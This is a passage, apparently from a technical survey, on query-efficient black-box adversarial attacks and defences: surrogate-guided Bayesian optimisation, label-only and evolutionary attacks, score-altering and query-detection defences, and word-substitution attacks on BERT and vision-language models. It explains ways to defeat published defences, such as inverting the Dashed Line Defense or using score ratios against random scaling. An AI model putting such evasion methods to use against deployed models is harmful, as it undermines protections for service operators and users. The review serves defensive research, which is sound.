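The variance formula stays the same. If the surrogate matched the target exactly, the prediction with λ = 1 would be right everywhere before the first query.

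Suppose the surrogate's margin in the two-tile example is 0.5·z1 + 0.4·z2 − 0.9. The attacker has queried (0, 0) and (1, 0), where the target's margins are −0.8 and −0.2 and the surrogate's are −0.9 and −0.4, so the differences are 0.1 and 0.2. With the same kernel as before and λ = 1, the predicted difference is 0.12 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The surrogate's margins there are 0 and −0.8, so the predicted target margins are 0.12 and −0.68. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation predicted −0.12 for both points and had to pick one at random. P-BO picks (1, 1) and succeeds on the third query.

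If the surrogate responds to the right-hand tile in the opposite way, the two predictions swap. P-BO then always wrongly chooses (1, −1) for its third query, while an attacker with no surrogate chooses correctly half the time.

### When the prior misleads

Cheng and colleagues derived a bound on the regret R_T, the total amount by which the first T queries fall short of the best possible loss:

R_T ≤ ‖f − λf′‖ · √(8·T·γ_T / log(1 + σ⁻²))

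Here γ_T is the most information that T queries could give about the function, and σ² is the noise variance used in the model, even though the query results are noise-free. The kernel defines the norm, which is larger for functions that are large or vary quickly. The surrogate affects only this norm, so the prior lowers the bound exactly when f − λf′ has a smaller norm than f.

The bound assumes an upper confidence bound with β equal to the unknown norm, but the experiments set β to 3. It also assumes a fixed λ, while the attack refits λ after every query. It therefore explains why a prior can help or hurt, but doesn't predict how many queries the attack will need.

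For a linear function, Cheng and colleagues treat the norm as proportional to the length of its slope vector. In the two-tile example, the target's slopes are (0.6, 0.3), with length 0.67. Subtracting the good surrogate's slopes, (0.5, 0.4), leaves a vector of length 0.14. Subtracting the misleading surrogate's slopes, (0.5, −0.4), leaves (0.1, 0.7), with length 0.71. With λ = 1, the misleading surrogate is therefore worse than no prior, even though it is right about the more important tile.

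If the two slope vectors have equal length, λ = 1 lowers the bound only when their cosine exceeds 0.5, which is hard to achieve in thousands of dimensions. The gradients in Du and colleagues' attack had an average cosine of only 0.36 on one tiny-ImageNet network.

A smaller weight removes the danger. The norm is smallest at λ = ⟨f, f′⟩/‖f′‖², where ⟨f, f′⟩ is the inner product that defines the norm. For the misleading surrogate, this gives λ = 0.44 and a norm of 0.61, slightly lower than with no prior. The best λ is never worse than λ = 0, but the gain may be small. When the cosine between f and f′ is 0.5, the best λ lowers the bound by only 13%.

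The attacker can't compute this λ because f is unknown away from the queried points. P-BO instead uses the smoothest function that passes through the observed differences r = v − λv′. Its squared norm is rᵀK⁻¹r, which can only underestimate the true value. For a fixed kernel, minimising this quantity is the same as maximising the marginal likelihood, and the solution is

λ = v′ᵀK⁻¹v / v′ᵀK⁻¹v′

This is a least-squares fit of the target's losses to the surrogate's. In practice, P-BO first rescales both sets of losses, then fits λ together with the kernel's hyperparameters.

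### What P-BO saves

Cheng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries. Each cell below gives the success rate, the mean number of queries for successful attacks, and the mean for all attacks with each failure counted as 1,000 queries. The last three targets are vision-language models, which describe an image in words.

| Target | No prior | λ = 1 | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
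| ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) | 99.6%; 83; 87 | 99.9%; 16; 17 | 100%; 15; 15 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 89.2%; 169; 259 | 60.8%; 186; 505 | 91.4%; 115; 191 |
| MobileNet-v2 (ImageNet) | 97.8%; 133; 152 | 78.7%; 136; 320 | 98.7%; 95; 107 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 77.5%; 219; 395 | 43.9%; 223; 659 | 83.6%; 189; 322 |
| InstructBLIP | 68.3%; 96; 383 | 95.8%; 16; 57 | 95.8%; 13; 54 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 79.2%; 58; 254 | 83.3%; 24; 187 | 90.8%; 27; 117 |
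| VPGTrans | 45.8%; 84; 580 | 91.7%; 21; 102 | 96.7%; 24; 56 |

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate removes most of the queries. The median attack takes 11 queries, and the first ten are random points, so at least half of the attacks had succeeded by the first query that the surrogate guided. An attacker who trusted the surrogate could have sent that perturbation first. The success rate of targeted attacks on the same network also rose, from 82.7% without a prior to 98.7%.

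On ImageNet, trusting the surrogate fully (λ = 1) harms the attack. On Inception v3, it fails on 39% of images, compared with 11% without a prior. Fitting λ avoids this harm and reduces queries by 18% to 30% across the three targets, counting failed attacks. After five rounds, the fitted λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. It was lowest for ViT-B/16, a transformer attacked with a convolutional surrogate.

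The ImageNet rows are for searches over all pixels. When Cheng and colleagues reduced the search space, Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate averaged 157 queries on Inception v3, including failures, compared with 191 for P-BO on all pixels. P-BO in the reduced space averaged about 132. Reducing the space also saved more queries than adding the surrogate on ViT-B/16, but not on MobileNet-v2.

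For the vision-language models, the attack had to remove the main object from the caption. Cheng and colleagues used 120 images, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a reduced search space, with MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate. The surrogate greatly reduced the number of queries on InstructBLIP and VPGTrans, probably because both, like MiniGPT-4, build on BLIP-2's image encoder. It helped less on mPLUG-Owl, which uses a different encoder.

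How much the prior helps depends on how well the surrogate matches the target. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, successful attacks took a mean of 15 queries with an ordinary surrogate, 66 with a surrogate trained to resist attacks, and 83 without a prior. Shared architecture does not fully explain which surrogates work best, since on ImageNet a Swin Transformer was a better surrogate than ResNet-152 even for attacks on the two convolutional targets.

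### Transferring part of a distribution

*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CG-Attack, which learns a distribution of promising perturbations from surrogate classifiers. The attack represents this distribution with a conditional flow, an invertible network that turns a normally distributed vector into a perturbation suited to a given image.

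1. Draw random perturbations around training images and compute their loss on the surrogates. Train the flow to make a perturbation more probable the closer it comes to fooling them.
2. For a new image, draw vectors from a normal distribution, pass them through the flow and query the resulting perturbations on the target.
3. If none succeeds, use CMA-ES to adapt the centre and spread of the normal distribution. Keep the flow itself fixed, and return to step 2.

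The normal distribution has few enough parameters to adjust using queries, but the flow has far too many to relearn this way. Feng and colleagues assume that the flow is similar across classifiers and that classifiers differ mainly in the centre and spread of the normal distribution.

On four CIFAR-10 networks, the median attack took one query. At least half of the attacks therefore succeeded before the evolution strategy had any feedback to learn from.

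In those tests, the surrogates and targets had the same training data. Feng and colleagues also trained surrogates on five of the ten classes and targets on the other five. The table gives the mean number of queries, counting each failed attack as the full budget of 10,000. It includes SignHunter, which uses no surrogate.

| Target | CG-Attack, same data | CG-Attack, different classes | SignHunter, same data | SignHunter, different classes |
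|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82 | 222 | 135 | 138 |
| DenseNet | 43 | 310 | 233 | 238 |
| VGG | 66 | 295 | 898 | 166 |
| PyramidNet | 30 | 189 | 408 | 272 |

With different classes, CG-Attack needs roughly three to seven times as many queries, and its mean is higher than SignHunter's on three of the four networks. About half of that mean comes from the 1% to 2% of images on which CG-Attack fails. Among successful attacks alone, its mean is lower than SignHunter's on all four networks, and Feng and colleagues therefore claim that the method is robust to such differences.

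Newer target models are even harder to attack. Song and colleagues found that, with 100 queries per image, CG-Attack succeeded on 44% of images against ResNet-50 but only 13% to 22% against five more recent architectures. Poor transfer from the surrogate classifier may not be the only cause, because the success rate of AdvFlow, which uses no surrogate, also fell, from 19% to between 3% and 8%.

### Correcting the surrogate during the attack

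Yang and colleagues' LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack) changes the surrogate during the attack. It alternates between transfer steps and a version of SimBA that more often picks pixels where the surrogate's gradient is large. Each query gives a known change Δ in the image and the resulting change c in the log-probability of the true class. After every 24 recorded queries, LeBA trains the surrogate so that its gradient predicts c from Δ and its output probabilities match the target's.

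Yang and colleagues built the attack up in stages, which shows how much each component saves. On Inception v3, with failures counted as 10,000 queries, SimBA averaged 1,075 queries. Choosing pixels with the surrogate's gradient lowered the average to 892, adding transfer steps lowered it to 373, and updating the surrogate during the attack lowered it to 302. The transfer steps produced two-thirds of the total saving, while updating the surrogate produced less than a tenth.

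The updates can still be useful over many attacks. A surrogate trained on the answers to queries on 1,000 images, with no further updates, cut the mean number of queries per successful attack on 1,000 new images from 183 to 151. Collecting those answers took roughly 300,000 queries, including those spent on failed attacks. At 32 fewer queries per image, the attacker would need to attack about 9,400 more images to save that many, though the initial queries also produced successful attacks on nearly all of the training images.

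### Likeness or search?

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, argue that such low query counts mainly reflect how similar the networks are. Their attack, GFCS, takes a fixed step along the surrogate's gradient and keeps it if the target's margin rises. Otherwise it tries the opposite direction, then random combinations of the gradients of the surrogate's class scores. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the median attack took 6 queries on VGG16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception v3.

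The surrogate's advantage comes from providing a gradient specific to each image. Lord and colleagues also collected adversarial perturbations from many images and extracted the directions that best described them all. Searching this fixed set worked about as well as searching low-frequency waves, but much worse than GFCS.

But the search method still affects the success rate when the surrogate stays the same. Using only the surrogate's gradient, GFCS succeeded on 59% of images on VGG16 and 38% on Inception v3, compared with 99.9% and 98.6% when it also used random combinations. Those combinations still depend on the surrogate resembling the target, since their directions come from the surrogate too. With four surrogates instead of one, the gradients alone succeeded on 80% of images on Inception v3.

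Step sizes also account for some of the differences between published methods. When Lord and colleagues reran P-RGF with a later method's settings, its median query count on VGG16 fell from 128 to 48. The later method's median was 44, so much of its apparent improvement over P-RGF had come from its settings.

Cheng and colleagues also tested P-BO without the Bayesian optimisation, sending perturbations that maximised the surrogate's loss until one worked. In the reduced space on Inception v3, this succeeded on 39.8% of images, with a median of 2 queries. Bayesian optimisation without the surrogate succeeded on 94.1%, and the two together on 94.4%. The surrogate made the search faster but barely increased the number of images it eventually fooled.

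The claim about likeness therefore largely holds for the median, which depends on images where the surrogate's first suggestions work, but it is much weaker for the success rate at a larger budget. A better test of the search would count queries only on images where direct transfer from the same surrogate fails.

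## Search with labels only or with altered scores

When candidates from a surrogate fail, the attacker has to learn from the target's outputs. Most search methods do this by comparing the margins of failed queries. A service can hide this information by returning only a label or by altering the scores it returns.

### When every failure looks the same

In the two-tile example, the margin is −0.5 at (1, −1) and −0.02 at (0.9, 0.8). A label-only attacker sees the true class both times, so it can't tell which point came closer to succeeding. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. A random guess here has a 1 in 144 chance of succeeding, so its answer carries about 0.06 bits on average.

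Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) applied Bayesian optimisation directly to label-only answers in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget*. Their objective is −1 while the model predicts the true class and 0 once it misclassifies the input. The rest of the method resembles their earlier score-based attack, with a Gaussian process, expected improvement and five random starting queries. It searches over tiles for the ℓ∞ norm and low-frequency waves for ℓ2.

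Until the attack succeeds, every observed value is −1. A constant mean fitted to these values is also −1, so the model predicts −1 everywhere and only its uncertainty σ varies. Expected improvement then reduces to about 0.4·σ, and the upper confidence bound to −1 + β·σ. Both rules pick the most uncertain point, which is usually far from all earlier queries. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the early answers are identical, but argue that the uncertainty still keeps the search away from points already queried.

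In the two-tile example, after a failure at (0, 0), the four corners tie as the most uncertain points. The search tries each once, in random order, and needs 2.5 more queries on average. Drawing corners at random with repeats allowed takes 4 on average, so avoiding repeats saves 1.5 queries. A grid with 972 tile values has 2^972 corners, so random draws would almost never repeat one.

Using only labels, with ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and a budget of 1,000 queries, the attack still succeeded on 67.5% of ImageNet images on ResNet-50, 78.5% on VGG16 and 44.3% on Inception v3. On ResNet-50, it averaged 46 queries per successful attack, or 356 per image if each failure counts as 1,000. Sign-OPT, the best competing attack tested, succeeded on only 10.3% of images on ResNet-50. The comparison did not include RayS, a label-only attack designed for the ℓ∞ norm.

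### Is it still optimisation?

Shukla and colleagues report that two other acquisition functions, the predicted mean alone and the probability of improvement, worked as well as expected improvement. While every query returns −1, the predicted mean is −1 everywhere and the probability of improvement is one half everywhere, so neither can guide the search. Expected improvement can still favour points where the prediction is more uncertain, but since it did no better, favouring them probably contributes little.

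The timing of the successes also resembles random guessing. If all images were equally hard, random guessing with a 67.5% success rate after 1,000 queries would average about 410 queries per success. A mean of 46 suggests that almost any large, smooth perturbation fools many of the images, and that the search uses most of its remaining queries on images that few such perturbations fool.

The search space matters much more. In the ℓ2 norm with ε = 20, the attack succeeded on 66.7% of images on ResNet-50 when it searched low-frequency waves, and on 33.3% when it searched a similar number of random vectors. When Shukla and colleagues also confined Sign-OPT to the waves, its success rate rose from 43.5% to 56.0% on ResNet-50 and from 60.6% to 70.8% on VGG16, where Bayesian optimisation reached 72.0%. This closed about half of the gap in success rate between the two methods on ResNet-50 and 90%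 of it on VGG16. Bayesian optimisation still needed far fewer queries per success than Sign-OPT, 55 against 903 on ResNet-50, but random guessing might also need far fewer.

Shukla and colleagues do not compare their attack with random search over the same waves or tiles. Their results therefore show that a good search space can let label-only attacks succeed with few queries, but not that the Gaussian process helps. Until its first success, the method spreads out its samples rather than optimising anything.

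### Turning labels into distances

In *BO-DBA*, Zhang and Yu (2021) argue that a Gaussian process cannot usefully model an objective that stays at −1 until the attack succeeds. They replace this objective with the distance, along a chosen direction, from the original image to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Queries may go beyond ε while the attacker measures this distance.

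In the two-tile example, the boundary lies at 2.67 times ε in the direction (1, −1), 1.33 times in the direction (1, 0) and 0.89 times in the direction (1, 1). These distances rank the directions just as margins would, and the attack succeeds once a distance falls below 1. To measure the distance along (1, 0), the attacker can query at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, where the label first changes, and then halve the interval with queries at 1.25, 1.375 and 1.3125. Six queries place the boundary between 1.3125 and 1.375. Each halving query gives close to one bit of information, because both answers are about equally likely. (The published algorithm has the two halving rules the wrong way round: a midpoint with the true class should become the lower end of the interval, not the upper.)

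Unlike gradient estimation, which needs accurate distances, Bayesian optimisation can work with rough ones. But measuring distances uses up queries, which leaves fewer directions for the model to learn from. Zhang and Yu compared their label-only attack with score-based Bayesian optimisation on ImageNet, using 300 queries and ε = 16/255. When both attacks searched the three parameters of a procedural texture, the label-only attack succeeded on 84% of images and the score-based one on 89%. When both searched 48 unknowns, the rates were 29% and 51%. If one distance takes about ten queries, 300 queries cover only 30 directions, which is far too few for 48 unknowns.

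Zhang and Yu report that their attack converges within 200 queries, while earlier label-only attacks need more than 15,000 to reach equally small perturbations. The 15,000 figure comes from an earlier paper, and those attacks searched all pixels rather than a few texture parameters. A fixed pattern of Perlin noise, one of these textures, fooled the classifier on 26.9% of images without any search. If different patterns succeeded independently, six random ones would fool about 85%. The patterns surely fool some of the same images, but random textures are another simple baseline that the tests lack.

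A label-only search that follows a single direction can also get stuck. In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran Sign-OPT from about 400 random starts on one handwritten digit. The final ℓ2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 on a neural network, compared with 1.41 to 1.47 for a white-box attack. They ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 on a classifier built from decision trees.

BOSH starts with a pool of 30 directions. It improves each one for a while with an existing attack, discards the worst and draws replacements using a simple form of Bayesian optimisation. The optimiser fits one probability density to the best 20% of all directions tried and another to the rest, then looks for new directions that are likely under the first and unlikely under the second. (The rule printed in the paper instead keeps the candidate with the lowest ratio of the first density to the second, which would select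 the least promising one.) Fitting these densities takes much less computation than fitting a Gaussian process when there are many data points.

BOSH uses about a tenth as many queries as running the underlying attack from many random starts. But it searches for the smallest possible perturbation, and maintaining a pool takes more queries than following one direction. It is therefore better suited to a researcher measuring a model's robustness than to an attacker with a few hundred queries.

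As with score-based attacks, a smaller search space can save many queries. *Spanning Attack* (2020) uses unlabelled data to choose a subspace and restricts existing attacks to it. In three tests, this roughly halved Sign-OPT's mean number of queries, for example from 2,392 to 1,053, while its success rate stayed at or rose to 100%.

### Evolution along the boundary

An evolutionary attack can start from an image that the model already misclassifies and rank candidates by their distance from the original image, which the attacker can compute without a query. It queries the model only to check whether each candidate is still misclassified, so it doesn't need to measure the distance to the decision boundary along different directions.

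Suppose the attacker in the two-tile example holds (1.2, 0.9), a misclassified point with an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 from the original. A mutation to (1.1, 0.6) is closer, at 1.25, and still misclassified, so it replaces the parent. A mutation to (0.9, 0.5) is even closer, but the model classifies it correctly, so the attack rejects it.

Dong and colleagues (2019) used this kind of search on face-recognition systems, with a version of CMA-ES that has one parent and one child per generation. The attack mutates a small image and enlarges it smoothly to full size. Duwe, Münz and Hoos write in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* that face-recognition systems are especially vulnerable, so success on them does not show how the attack performs on other classifiers. The attack can also be slow because it evaluates one candidate at a time, although a graphics processor could evaluate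 many at once.

In 2026, Duwe and colleagues introduced DACES, which uses diagonal CMA-ES with a population of 23. It starts at the original image and widens the search distribution until some candidates are misclassified. It then saves queries in three stages:

1. Query only the candidate closest to the original. While it is misclassified, assume that the others are too.
2. Once the closest candidate gets the true class, query the six closest, which have most of the influence on the next generation.
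3. When at least three-quarters of those six get the true class, query the whole population. Return to the second stage if the share falls again.

Skipping queries lets the search run for 80% more generations on the same budget. The assumption in the first stage can be wrong, because a distant candidate may lie in a region where the model classifies correctly.

Duwe and colleagues gave each attack 30,000 queries per image and added up the size of its perturbations over the whole run, so lower totals are better. Averaged over seven ImageNet networks, DACES's total was 43% lower than the one-parent version's and 21% lower than that of HopSkipJump, which estimates the orientation of the boundary from random queries near it.

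The paper claims the best average performance on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but DACES ranks third on CIFAR-100 in the paper's own results. Even the one-parent version did slightly better than DACES on the three convolutional CIFAR-100 networks, and that version's poor average comes entirely from one transformer. DACES also needs a fairly large query budget. On two ImageNet ResNets, another attack found smaller perturbations than DACES up to about 3,000 queries.

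### Multiplying the scores by a random factor

A service that needs to return scores can alter them without changing the predicted class. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) propose multiplying all the model's raw scores by a random positive factor m, drawn again for each query, to disrupt score-based attacks. The margin f becomes m·f, which has the same sign, so the attacker can still recognise a success but can no longer reliably compare failed attempts.

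A single low draw of m can block further progress. Suppose the current best perturbation has a true margin of −0.8, which was multiplied by m = 0.6, so the attacker recorded −0.48. A much better candidate with a true margin of −0.2 looks better only if its own m is below 2.4. That happens 20% of the time if m is uniform between 0.5 and 10, and 0.2% of the time if it is uniform between 0.5 and 1,000.

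The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 for ImageNet with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| ZO-signSGD, a gradient estimator | 79.2% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

The wider range cut the success rate of BruSLeAttack, the sixth attack tested, from 100% to 37.3% when it could change 0.2% of the pixels. When Square Attack succeeded against the wider range, it needed only 14 queries on average. If it did not succeed almost at once, it rarely succeeded later, as one would expect if its comparisons had become useless. NES kept the highest success rate, perhaps because it never compares a new answer with a stored best one, so a single lucky draw cannot block its progress.

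An attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, averaging 100 repeats restored Square Attack's success rate to 72–74%, with a mean of about 2,100 queries per success. Without the defence, the attack succeeded on every image in about 115 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that a wider range of m forces the attacker to average more answers. But if the attacker averages raw scores, the random error in the scale after 100 repeats is 5% to 6% for either range.

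An attacker may not need averaging. In this threat model, the service multiplies all the raw scores by the same factor before returning them, which leaves the ratio between two score gaps unchanged. If the top three scores are 5, 4 and 1, the gap between the first and second is a quarter of the gap between the first and third, and it is still a quarter when the scores are scaled to 35, 28 and 7. The attacker could search on such a ratio instead of the margin. The published tests cover averaging but not this approach.

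The defence also does nothing against label-only attacks, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge. They focus on score-based attacks because label-only attacks typically need thousands of queries, but this is no longer generally true. DPAttack succeeded on 83.5% of images on ResNet-50 within 300 queries. Even Shukla and colleagues' nearly blind search reached 67.5% within 1,000 queries, with the same ε and type of network, while Square Attack reached 48.5% within 10,000 against the scaled scores. An attacker facing this defence may therefore do better by ignoring the scores.

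Honest users still get the correct labels, but the confidence scores are less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one. With the wider range, about 99% of answers have their score gaps multiplied by more than ten, so the stated confidence is almost always close to 100%. Adding random noise to the input image, an older defence, instead lowered accuracy by up to 4 percentage points in the same tests.

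### Folding the margin back on itself

The Dashed Line Defense of Fu and colleagues replaces an earlier method, AAA, which remaps the scores so that an attacker's progress looks like failure over parts of the margin's range. Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat AAA by reversing direction whenever the search stalls. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, reversals raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%.

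The Dashed Line Defense tries to mislead the attacker in both directions. Write L for the loss, which is the margin with its sign flipped and is positive until the attack succeeds. The defence divides the range of L into intervals of length τ = 6, and each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two rules. If r is the distance of L from the bottom of its interval, the service reports that bottom value plus

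- 1.8 + 0.7·r in one set of strips
- 1.8 − 0.3·r in the other.

Suppose a candidate has a true loss of 3.1 and falls in a strip of the second kind, so the attacker sees 0.87. An improvement to 3.0 falls in a strip of the first kind and appears as 3.9, so the attacker rejects it. Every other improvement within the interval also appears worse than 0.87. The search can progress only if a single change is large enough to bring L to zero or below, and that change would already fool the model.

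Fu and colleagues tested the defence only against versions of Square Attack, with 2,500 queries per ImageNet image and ε = 0.05. On a WideResNet-50, the ordinary attack left 1.6% accuracy without the defence and 72.3% with it. Reversing the search direction left 71.9% against the defence. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, was the most effective tactic and left 60.9%. But annealing was weak even against the undefended model, where it left 58.1%, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform in the worst case.

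An attacker who knows the constants in the formulas can also calculate the true loss, which these tactics do not attempt. Within each interval, the first rule always gives a value above 1.8 and the second a value below it, so the attacker can tell which rule to invert. A report of 3.9 gives r = (3.9 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.0, and a report of 0.87 gives r = (1.8 − 0.87)/0.3 = 3.1. This needs no extra queries, so the protection depends on keeping the constants secret.

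The defence needs almost no extra computation and never changes the label. But it can shift the gap between the top two raw scores by up to 6, which changes their odds by a factor of up to about 400. A user might see two labels nearly tied when the model originally gave one of them a probability close to 1.

### Pointing the gradient elsewhere

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses the defender's access to the model to compute, for each query, how every raw score depends on the pixels. The defence then adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer points away from the true one, without changing the predicted class. For ImageNet, it optimises the probabilities of only 20 classes.

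They compared it with several earlier defences, including random scaling and AAA, at a budget of 1,000 queries. The table shows success rates for these three on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Attack | No defence | Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | AAA | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
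| BruSLeAttack | 79.8% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, Square Attack had a success rate of 26.7% against AAA and 33.8% against gradient confusion. Javeri and colleagues then tried two more attacks, one that averages repeated answers and one that reverses direction, and reported the higher of the two success rates as the worst case. For gradient confusion this was 30.1%, lower than for the ordinary attack. Even with 33.8% as its worst case, gradient confusion still does better than random scaling, at 36.2%, and AAA, at 40.5% with reversals.

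The redirected gradient may not explain these results. The supporting theory for gradient estimators relies on an angle of more than 90° between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees. On ImageNet images, the measured angles ranged from about 25° to 84°, with many near 50°. A small step 50° off the true gradient still gains 64% as much as a step along it, and NES works with estimates that are almost perpendicular to the true gradient. For random search, an angle of 50° makes about 28% of accept-or-reject decisions wrong, which should slow an attack but not stop it. Irregular jumps in the altered scores from one query to the next may contribute more to these results.

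The defence leaves accuracy unchanged and adds about 15% to the time each answer takes. It distorts the scores more than rival defences do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to 0.58 on average, which means that about 29 percentage points of probability move between classes. The average total for random scaling is 0.33. The defence's 0.58 exceeds the limit of 0.5 set for the optimisation, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities afterwards.

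### Values, rankings and noise

Finite differences, NES and the bandit attack depend on the size of small differences between scores, so even modest noise can hide those differences unless the attack averages many queries. Square Attack, differential evolution and CMA-ES need only the ranking of the candidates, but this doesn't help when each answer has its own random factor or when the service reverses the order of nearby candidates. A genetic algorithm that keeps its best member and that member's old score can, like Square Attack, hold on to a candidate that scored well only by chance. Querying the best member again in each generation would fix this and take one extra query per generation.

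A Gaussian process can model noise. Random scaling produces noise proportional to the margin, but taking the logarithm of the margin's size turns the random factor into an added term with constant variance. That term is not normally distributed, so the fit would be imperfect. The Dashed Line Defense breaks the assumption that the margin is smooth, but the loss it reports still changes in the right direction on average. If half of the strips follow each rule, the average reported loss rises by 0.2 for every unit of true loss within an interval. A search that averages over many nearby perturbations could follow this weaker slope, given enough queries.

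These are predictions from the formulas. None of the published tests of the three defences used Gaussian-process searches, genetic algorithms or CMA-ES, and NES was the only evolution strategy tested.

Meta-learning and surrogate classifiers have an advantage here because they get some of their information from sources other than the target. A meta-trained generator such as MCG can still succeed on its first query when scores are altered, because that query doesn't depend on any earlier output from the target. Altered scores would interfere with later corrections, however, and a surrogate trained to imitate the target's scores would learn the false ones.

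### Detecting runs of similar queries

A service can look for signs of an attack in its query log instead of altering its answers. It stores a compact fingerprint of each image, compares new images with earlier ones and counts close matches. When an account sends too many near-duplicates, the service can refuse further queries or refer the case to a human reviewer.

If all of an attack's queries stay within ε of the original in the ℓ∞ norm, no two queries can differ by more than 2ε in any pixel value. With ε = 0.05, that is about 26 of 255 brightness steps, so even a search that spreads out its queries sends images that look alike. Gradient estimators such as NES are even more conspicuous, because the samples for each estimate are nearly identical. Label-only attacks that measure distances also send several images along the same line, and those that follow the boundary send ever closer versions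 of the same picture.

Honest users can look like attackers when they submit frames from a video, photographs taken in quick succession or resized copies of one picture. A high threshold avoids these false alarms but gives an attacker more tries. For example, if a service stopped each attack after 50 similar queries, DPAttack would still succeed on 55% of images on ResNet-50. A useful test of a detector therefore has to measure how many honest accounts it flags as well as how early it stops an attack.

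Detection also complements random scaling. An attacker who averages 100 answers to cancel the random factor sends the same image 100 times, and such repeats are easy to find. Dashtbani and colleagues also note that the extra queries would make an attack easier to detect. A detector leaves the scores intact for honest users, but the service has to store a record of their images and search it on every query.

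## Search over words, graphs and prompts

A detector can match an attack's images because each differs only slightly from the last, but edits to text and graphs are discrete. An attacker either replaces a word or keeps it, and either adds a link to a graph or leaves it out, so there is no ε-ball and no step size to shrink. A single edit can also spoil the input by changing its true class along with the predicted one, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review.

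The attacker therefore has to decide beforehand which edits are allowed. For text, attackers usually list synonyms for each word, and the search space is every combination of choices from those lists. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) also attacked protein classifiers, using laboratory data to decide which amino acids could replace one another. For graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, the rule depends on the task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) attacked one classifier that counts the separate pieces of a graph. Before querying the classifier, they discarded any edit that changed the true count.

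Synonym lists are a weaker safeguard against changes in meaning than an ε limit. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the attack changed "best" to "allright" in a review of a massage, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. A human reader would also find the altered review less positive, but the attack still counts as a success.

### A kernel that counts matching words

Bayesian optimisation needs a kernel that works without coordinates. Lee and colleagues compare two texts a and b position by position:

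k(a, b) = s²·∏ᵢ exp(−dᵢ/βᵢ)

Here dᵢ is 0 if the texts have the same word at position i and 1 otherwise. Each position has its own length scale βᵢ, fitted to the past queries. A small βᵢ means that changing the word at position i strongly affects the margin, so the fit also estimates which words matter.

Suppose a sentence has two replaceable words and an original margin of −0.8. Replacing the first word with A adds 0.6 to the margin, and B adds 0.2. For the second word, C adds 0.3 and D subtracts 0.1. Only A with C succeeds, with a margin of 0.1. The attacker has queried the original and A alone, and each word that differs between two sentences halves the kernel. With s = 1 and a prior mean of zero, the model predicts −0.10 for both A with C and A with D, and −0.33 for B alone. Expected improvement is 0.40 for the first two and 0.26 for B, so the attacker picks one of the first two at random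 and succeeds on the third or fourth query. The kernel treats all synonyms as equally different, so the model cannot rank C above D until the attacker has tried one of them.

Gradient ascent cannot maximise the acquisition function over words, so Lee and colleagues score only the texts that differ from the best one so far by a single word. They send the target model four high-scoring texts at a time, chosen to differ from one another.

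For long inputs, the attack splits the text into blocks of 40 words and changes one block at a time, starting with the block whose deletion changes the margin most. It fits the surrogate model to a varied sample of the queries made for that block, so the fitting time no longer grows with the cube of the total number of queries.

The paper presents splitting the input into blocks as a way to save both queries and computation. On a long review, the combination of splitting the text and sampling past queries cut the running time, but in a test on proteins the effect on queries was mixed. With blocks of 2 amino acids, the attack took 186 queries and succeeded on 94.6% of inputs. With blocks of 80, it took 57 queries and always succeeded, but it replaced 25.1% of the amino acids instead of 3.5%. The attack can then use more queries to undo unnecessary replacements. This brought the share replaced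 below 3% for both block sizes and raised the totals to 428 and 403 queries, respectively. Blocks of 10 had the lowest total, at 272.

### Greedy and population searches on text

Most rival attacks on text are greedy. They rank the words by importance, for example by deleting each in turn, then work down the list and replace each word at most once. A text of 20 words with five options for each, including the original, has about 95 trillion possible combinations. A greedy attack chooses from 81 of them, according to Lee and colleagues' formula.

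Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) is a population method in which candidates move towards the best ones found so far. In text attacks, they move by copying words from those best candidates. The table shows attacks on BERT, a language model trained here as a classifier. In each row, the Bayesian attack used the same synonym lists as the method it is compared with, and the mean query counts include failed attacks.

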